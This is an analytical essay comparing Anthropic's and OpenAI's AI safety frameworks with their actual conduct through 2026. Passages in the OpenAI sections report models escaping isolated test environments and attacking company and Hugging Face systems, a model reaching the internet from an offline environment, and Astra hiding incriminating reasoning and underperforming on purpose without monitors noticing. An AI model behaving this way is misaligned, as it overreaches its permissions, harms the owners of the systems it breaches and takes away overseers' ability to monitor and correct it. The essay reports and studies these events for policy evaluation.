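Most of the evidence about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes from what the company promised and what it then did, because nobody can measure the policy's effect on AI catastrophes. Economists judging Responsible Care, by contrast, could count toxic releases and accidents at thousands of plants. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023 and keeps a log of the changes, so its promises are fairly easy to trace.

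### What the early versions promised

The first version set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records some other early promises that included numbers. Anthropic promised to evaluate its models every three months, devote 1 percent of computing power to drawing out their abilities, and keep a sixfold margin between the models it had tested and the next threshold.

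| Version | In force from | Pausing | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Promise kept | Most numbers removed; outside expert input and a threshold for AI research added |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Promise kept | More thresholds; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Promise kept | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
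| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise now depends on competitors | Safety roadmaps and risk reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic notes that it may pause even when not required to | Threshold for AI research clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change | A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change | Threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons revised |
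| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change | Threshold for AI research narrowed; fewer staff must see full risk reports; redactions disclosed |

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the 1 percent rule with a promise to match the effort it expected from attackers, and the sixfold margin with an informal estimate. It also doubled the time between evaluations to six months. It had sensible reasons, because the three-month interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well, and nobody knew enough about evaluations to say how large the margin should be. But the new promise is much harder for an auditor to check than the 1 percent rule, because it depends on how hard a hypothetical attacker would try rather than on how much computing power the company used.

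The same version also strengthened the policy by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, and to seek criticism of that case inside and outside the company. Anthropic had previously relied on tests chosen in advance, which a dangerous model might pass because its abilities were of an unexpected kind.

### The decision to activate ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It had ruled out that its earlier models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model could give such help.

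In one of the tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model, people who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Those who had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, scored 42 percent. A plan is a long way from a weapon because someone still has to do the laboratory work, but Anthropic could not confidently call a model harmless when people using it scored two and a half times as high.

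The new safeguards included filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check requests and answers for signs of weapons work. Anthropic exempted some trusted users, paid outsiders to find ways round the filters, and tightened the security of the model's weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barred the company from training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept this promise and went somewhat beyond it by activating safeguards when it was unsure whether they were needed. The claim that Anthropic followed its policy therefore has good support here, although the company had changed the standard shortly before it had to meet it.

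Seven weeks before the release, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Eight days before the release, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

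Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting past the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model. But a single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, which weakens this argument. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the standard as it stood in early March.

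### Whether Anthropic would have done it anyway

The best evidence that the policy influenced this decision is a document that Anthropic published in October 2024, seven months before the release. It described the planned ASL-3 safeguards in detail, including real-time filters, slower monitoring for subtler misuse, and fake model weights to lure intruders. Anthropic said its teams were already building the safeguards against misuse, and it tied them to the policy's thresholds. Historians of Shell have looked for this kind of contemporaneous record and mostly not found it.

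Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, but applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and the lower standard to Sonnet 4. If it had wanted the filters only to protect its reputation, it would have had some reason to put them on both models. Its choice matched its evaluation results, which suggests that the policy helped determine which model got the stricter safeguards.

Even without a policy, a company worried about lawsuits might have protected its most capable model first. Several other developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons, so Anthropic might have done so anyway. But many of them had frameworks like Anthropic's, so their conduct is a poor guide to what would have happened if nobody had written one.

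The claim that the policy changed Anthropic's decisions is plausible, and probably the strongest anyone can make for it. The policy most likely affected when the safeguards were ready and which model received them. Internal schedules could show whether Anthropic had planned to release Opus 4 earlier, or without the filters, until somebody invoked the policy. The claim that the policy prevented harm is unproven, because nobody knows whether the filters have stopped a person who would otherwise have built a weapon.

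### Known lapses, and goals met early

In 2024 Anthropic admitted to late evaluations, weak tests and two other lapses. Staff had changed the tasks in a test of how well models work on their own without updating the policy that specified those tasks. In another domain, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic dealt with several of these lapses partly by relaxing the rules. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, removed the fixed margin, and clarified the passage about changing tests. It concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility" and that it should keep better track of compliance. Some of this was reasonable, because a rule shouldn't cause hurried testing. But looser rules can reduce the number of breaches even if conduct stays the same, so an auditor would have to measure every year's conduct against the same version of the policy to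 judge whether Anthropic's adherence has improved.

The policy page listed no further lapses as of May 2026, but this is only weak evidence of good conduct because Anthropic decides what goes on the page. The current version of the policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Much like the auditors of Responsible Care, the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures reduced risk.

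Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published safety goals with target dates, and it has met some of them early. In April it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" research projects on security, though launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it. A later goal was harder. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters, and that it wanted the method to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined.

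Anthropic compared an automated system with bounty programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. It judged the result itself, but it had written down the goal and comparison method in February, so it had little room to redefine success afterwards.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unconditional pause

With version 3.0, Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

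Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

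Anthropic also had practical reasons for the rewrite. According to an automated summary of the announcement, MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it had found capability thresholds more blurred than it expected, regulation slow to arrive, and the highest safety levels almost impossible for one company to reach. Two weeks before the rewrite, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not require one.

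Karnofsky expected the change to upset people who thought Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably. He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also weakens the case that the earlier versions did much to restrain Anthropic. If the company could always withdraw the pause when it became too burdensome, the promise would have mattered little in the situations where people most wanted to rely on it.

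The political communication scholar David Karpf doubts that any voluntary promise can solve this problem. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the moral concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot be aligned with his financial interests, and that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf was responding to a later essay, but his objection also applies to the rewrite, since a company that profits from continuing is a poor judge of whether a competitor's behaviour has released it from a promise to stop.

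Anthropic's argument does show that an unconditional pause could backfire. The question is what the company should do when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are. Under the current version, it must delay in only two situations, both of which involve a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
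- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In both cases, Anthropic needs good evidence about its competitors before it has to stop, so when the evidence is unclear, it may continue. It could instead have promised to stop unless it had clear evidence that a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. That would still have addressed the collective action problem, but it would have required the company to stop much more often.

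Its promises about security changed in a similar way. For models that greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would make theft difficult even for well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour.

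The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight trust in the table, must now both approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. These measures make it easier for outsiders to criticise a decision but do not stop Anthropic from making it.

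### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

The threshold for automated AI research got its first serious test in 2026. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Progress at twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

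Anthropic revised this threshold twice before meeting it. In April it specified that the doubling applied to AI's overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI was speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. It explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which was hard to define. The reasoning is coherent, but the change made the threshold harder to reach while the company was approaching it.

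Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81, a difference far smaller than the likely error in such measurements. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

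On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but readers can't check the first one properly because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts.

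Waiting for certainty would have been worse, because a threshold that includes expectations can give an earlier warning. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But meeting the threshold had modest consequences. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to have adequate safeguards or stop, whereas version 3.4 mainly obliged it to carry out its own security and monitoring plans and report on them. If it heavily redacted a public report on models above the threshold, it also had to give outside reviewers the full text, except for anything it had to withhold for legal reasons.

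### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Someone looking only at which models were on sale might wrongly credit the withdrawal to a safety framework.

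The policy can't be credited with the models' withdrawal, because Anthropic had judged that it could offer them and stopped because the government made it. Version 3.4 took effect a week after the models returned, and its log lists five changes but contains no reference to the withdrawal. Whether the withdrawal made anyone safer is a separate question about export controls.

### The November delay and the hold on releases

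In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

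*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Amodei attributes the delay to a recent decision to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend) than the company had at the time. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

The policy did not clearly require it. Anthropic would have had to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, but Amodei wrote in the same passage that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also did not claim to have strong evidence that all of Anthropic's competitors had their risks under control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" first steps towards the laws he wants governments to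 pass.

The policy may still have contributed to the delay. Anthropic reported meeting the threshold for AI research in the month the delay began. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which the policy also emphasises at that threshold. On 19 October the company had published a new safety roadmap under the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the roadmap called for a framework on the pace of development, to go with rules about dangerous models. People who were already measuring acceleration and writing risk reports could more easily have persuaded Amodei that he needed more time.

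On the available evidence, the delay was an executive choice, possibly informed by work done under the policy. The minutes of the meeting where Anthropic decided on the delay would be much better evidence than its timing. The policy would deserve part of the credit if staff had argued that the November finding called for stronger safeguards first, but little if Amodei had already settled on a delay when he wrote his September essay.

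Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Amodei's condition for resuming general releases is better misuse filters, which have been central to the policy since ASL-3, so the hold is easier to connect to the policy than the training delay is. But in version 3.4 Anthropic promises only to keep its filters at least as robust as before, not to withhold a model until they improve. Version 2.2 came closer to requiring such a hold, so Anthropic chose to withhold models after it had stopped promising to do so.

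It is hard to say how much these choices hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as the essay contained several pieces of news, but a rise is what we would expect if investors thought the delay would do little harm or would help the company's reputation.

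### How much time the delay bought

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI development, which projects when AI will reach milestones such as automating all AI research. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of possible dates, and the forecasters report the middle of the range. They assumed that Anthropic postponed the pretraining run by six weeks but continued its other research. On that assumption, AI reaches the milestones only about two and a half days later, or about 6 percent of the six weeks.

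A likely reason is that much of the work that improves the next model continues in the meantime. Researchers can keep finding more efficient training methods and run experiments on the computers set aside for pretraining. When pretraining begins in January, it may therefore produce a better model than it would have in November.

The forecasters estimated a larger effect for another of Anthropic's promises. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, they estimate it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model and interrupts the process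 by which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

Lifland's group wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, so it had some reason to find six weeks inadequate. But it wrote that its model probably underestimates the delay slightly, and welcomed the waiting period. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

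The estimate covers only the pretraining delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which could slow it down for longer. But a delay at one company does little to postpone what a competitor a few months behind will soon build.

The figure of two to three days also doesn't measure how much safer the delay made anyone. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. If Anthropic used the six weeks to close a security hole that a foreign intelligence service would have exploited, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later, but minor repairs would bring little benefit. Security tests from before and after the delay would help show which is closer to the truth.

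### What Anthropic credits the policy with

Anthropic and its chief executive have made many statements about what the company's approach has achieved, but only some of them concern the policy. The table sorts the main statements by type of claim.

| Claim | What Anthropic or Amodei has said | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and laws followed | They did; Anthropic's influence is plausible but unmeasured |
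| Adherence | Anthropic activated ASL-3, had only minor lapses in its first year and met some goals early | Good for ASL-3; the rest depends largely on its own judgment |
| Decision | The policy pushed Anthropic to develop stronger safeguards | Plausible, with support from the plans of October 2024 |
| Decision | Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months | Amodei credits the company's general approach, not a rule in the policy |
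| Outcome | Anthropic's approach could reduce the overall risk from AI | Unproven, and not specifically about the policy |

The claim that the policy influenced laws has some support from outside Anthropic. GovAI writes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But GovAI credits the frameworks as a group, and lawmakers might have written similar rules without Anthropic's example. Drafts and committee papers could show which passages lawmakers borrowed.

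Anthropic calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning a public goal made several parts of the company do difficult work they would otherwise have put off. It lists this among the policy's past successes and designed its safety roadmaps to have the same effect. The ASL-3 filters are a good example, because Anthropic described them publicly before it needed them. A researcher could test the idea more generally by comparing how quickly the company completed safety projects it had announced with how quickly it completed similar ones it had kept private.

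Amodei made the claim about Mythos in an October post defending the company's record, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). A four-month hold is a substantial decision if Anthropic could otherwise have released the model. But Amodei offered it as an example of the "race to the top", his name for acting responsibly so that competitors feel pressure to do the same.

Amodei describes how this pressure works in his November essay. When a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for safety frameworks to have spread, and it is easy to test, because recruiters at the other companies would remember such conversations or have notes on them.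 So far the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold and costly decisions but considers its safety culture inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. So even if the race to the top succeeded and every company copied Anthropic, the result could still be too dangerous.

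Anthropic's risk reports come closest to supporting an outcome claim. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length about the danger from misaligned models and concludes, for example, that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent several other kinds of catastrophe. Even if these conclusions are correct, they describe how large the risk is without showing how much the policy reduced it. The models might have been about as safe under another policy or none. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to estimate what it would have done without the policy.

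## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: promises compared with conduct

OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches the highest level of danger, which it calls Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the same rule from its own policy in 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level, and it released Astra to the public less than a month later. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure, but the best-known dispute about it concerns a safety report that came out weeks after the model it described.

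### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). In that version, staff scored each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

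The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels and three areas. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological weapon without human help |
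| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

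A High model needs strong safeguards before release and tight security while staff develop it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework gives many examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It only instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. He also appoints the group's members for a year at a time. The board can reverse his decisions, and its safety committee oversees the process.

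It is less clear who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What critics made of the 2025 version

The removal of persuasion from the framework drew the most attention, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, that society as a whole had to deal with many of the risks, and that its other rules already banned political manipulation.

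Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to respond, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The first version of the framework described a model at the Critical threshold as one that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, at least for a model that persuasive, because someone could use it to do harm on the scale OpenAI cares about.

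Another change improved how OpenAI judges its safeguards. The company used to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities on the protected model. It now considers that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. A protected model might refuse every question in a test and still answer an attacker who words the question differently.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient. An auditor could check that the group received a report, but would have no fixed standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

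Critics also worried that OpenAI was rushing its safety reviews. The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened them since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He could be right, since software can run many tests faster than people can. Checking this would require comparing how many known problems the short and long reviews each caught.

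### The clause about careless rivals

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

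Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests about biology, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50. Determined attackers can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 80 would add little danger. It would still be more careful than the rival. But if every company had a clause allowing this and used it, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

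OpenAI's clause is still stricter than the conditions in Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI needs good evidence about a rival before it may relax, while Anthropic has to stop only if it has good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, although it was in a close race at the time.

### The first High models

OpenAI's handling of biological risk is the clearest case of the framework working as intended. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI published its plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other software to complete tasks, and treated it as High. It took this precaution without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

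The threshold came first, then the plan and then the model, as one would expect if the framework affected the decision. But Anthropic had activated similar safeguards for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, so OpenAI might have done the same to avoid looking careless, even without a framework.

OpenAI also prepared early for cybersecurity risks. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* in December 2025 that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

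The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

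The framework's wording supports the critics. Its list of required safeguards doesn't include any such condition. It mentions long periods of independent work only in the neighbouring description of the danger, that such a model might evade the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant. But if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after a release, its claim to have followed the framework means less.

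### Astra and the August pause

The danger described in that passage became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

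Astra was not involved, but on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from separate tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

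On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. It included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but the dates suggest that the incident started the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense. If it was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, at least two days before the company made its formal finding about Astra and the threshold. Earlier test results may still have contributed to the pause.

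The framework much more plausibly led to the restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in April 2025, tested Astra against it, and restricted the model within a day of finding that it might qualify. OpenAI wrote that the restrictions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run it. Fortune (2026) cited experts who estimated that the computing used to investigate the July incident alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

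It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the rule about halting development, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security requirements. In OpenAI's defence, the rule applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was writing stricter requirements during those weeks. But OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing its own standard and declaring the standard met. An auditor would want to know when OpenAI finished that standard, and whether anyone trained Astra between 6 August and that date.

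OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so. The company announced a rewrite only after Astra had neared the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It released Astra on 3 September while still using the 2025 definition of Critical, and no third version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

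Two companies with similar frameworks also behaved differently that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement came days after Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Their situations weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that a framework alone did not determine whether a company slowed down.

### Why OpenAI judged Astra safe to release

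On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, so this calculation only shows why OpenAI needs those filters.

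OpenAI also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, complicates this result by acknowledging that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

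OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better or that monitors found its misbehaviour harder to recognise. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded monitors mostly when instructed to, and that it respected security limits better than its predecessor in other tests. This is reasonable, but a model with a hidden problem would also do well on some of those tests. Studies of the model's internal workings would be better evidence because they don't depend on its written reasoning.

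OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's research vice-president, had told reporters in August that the company did have requirements for safe development, which varied with the level of risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports her remarks and adds that the real test is whether the next framework makes the emergency measures permanent.

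### The September pause and safety cases

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have been offline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

The framework did not clearly require this pause. When OpenAI has evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, the 2025 version requires it to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. Doubts about the security of the training environment could have justified a pause under the rule about Critical models, but OpenAI gave the incident itself as the reason. OpenAI therefore seems to have done more than its written rules required, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November.

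During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than reactors or aircraft.

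Safety cases could reduce the danger that a model goes unprotected because a poor test wrongly placed it below a threshold. A safety case requires developers to give positive reasons for believing that a run is safe. To claim that a model cannot reach the internet, for example, they would need to list the possible routes out, show that each one is blocked, report what happened when testers tried to break through, and explain what would stop the model if a block failed. A safety case can still be wrong, especially if its writers want the run to continue, but critics can at least see which step to challenge.

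In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages in the life of a model and said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
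| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI's safeguards depend on how much it trusts the model. During research, the company does not think it can rely on alignment alone, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of that isolation. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so safety depends much more on how the model behaves. OpenAI can halt training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

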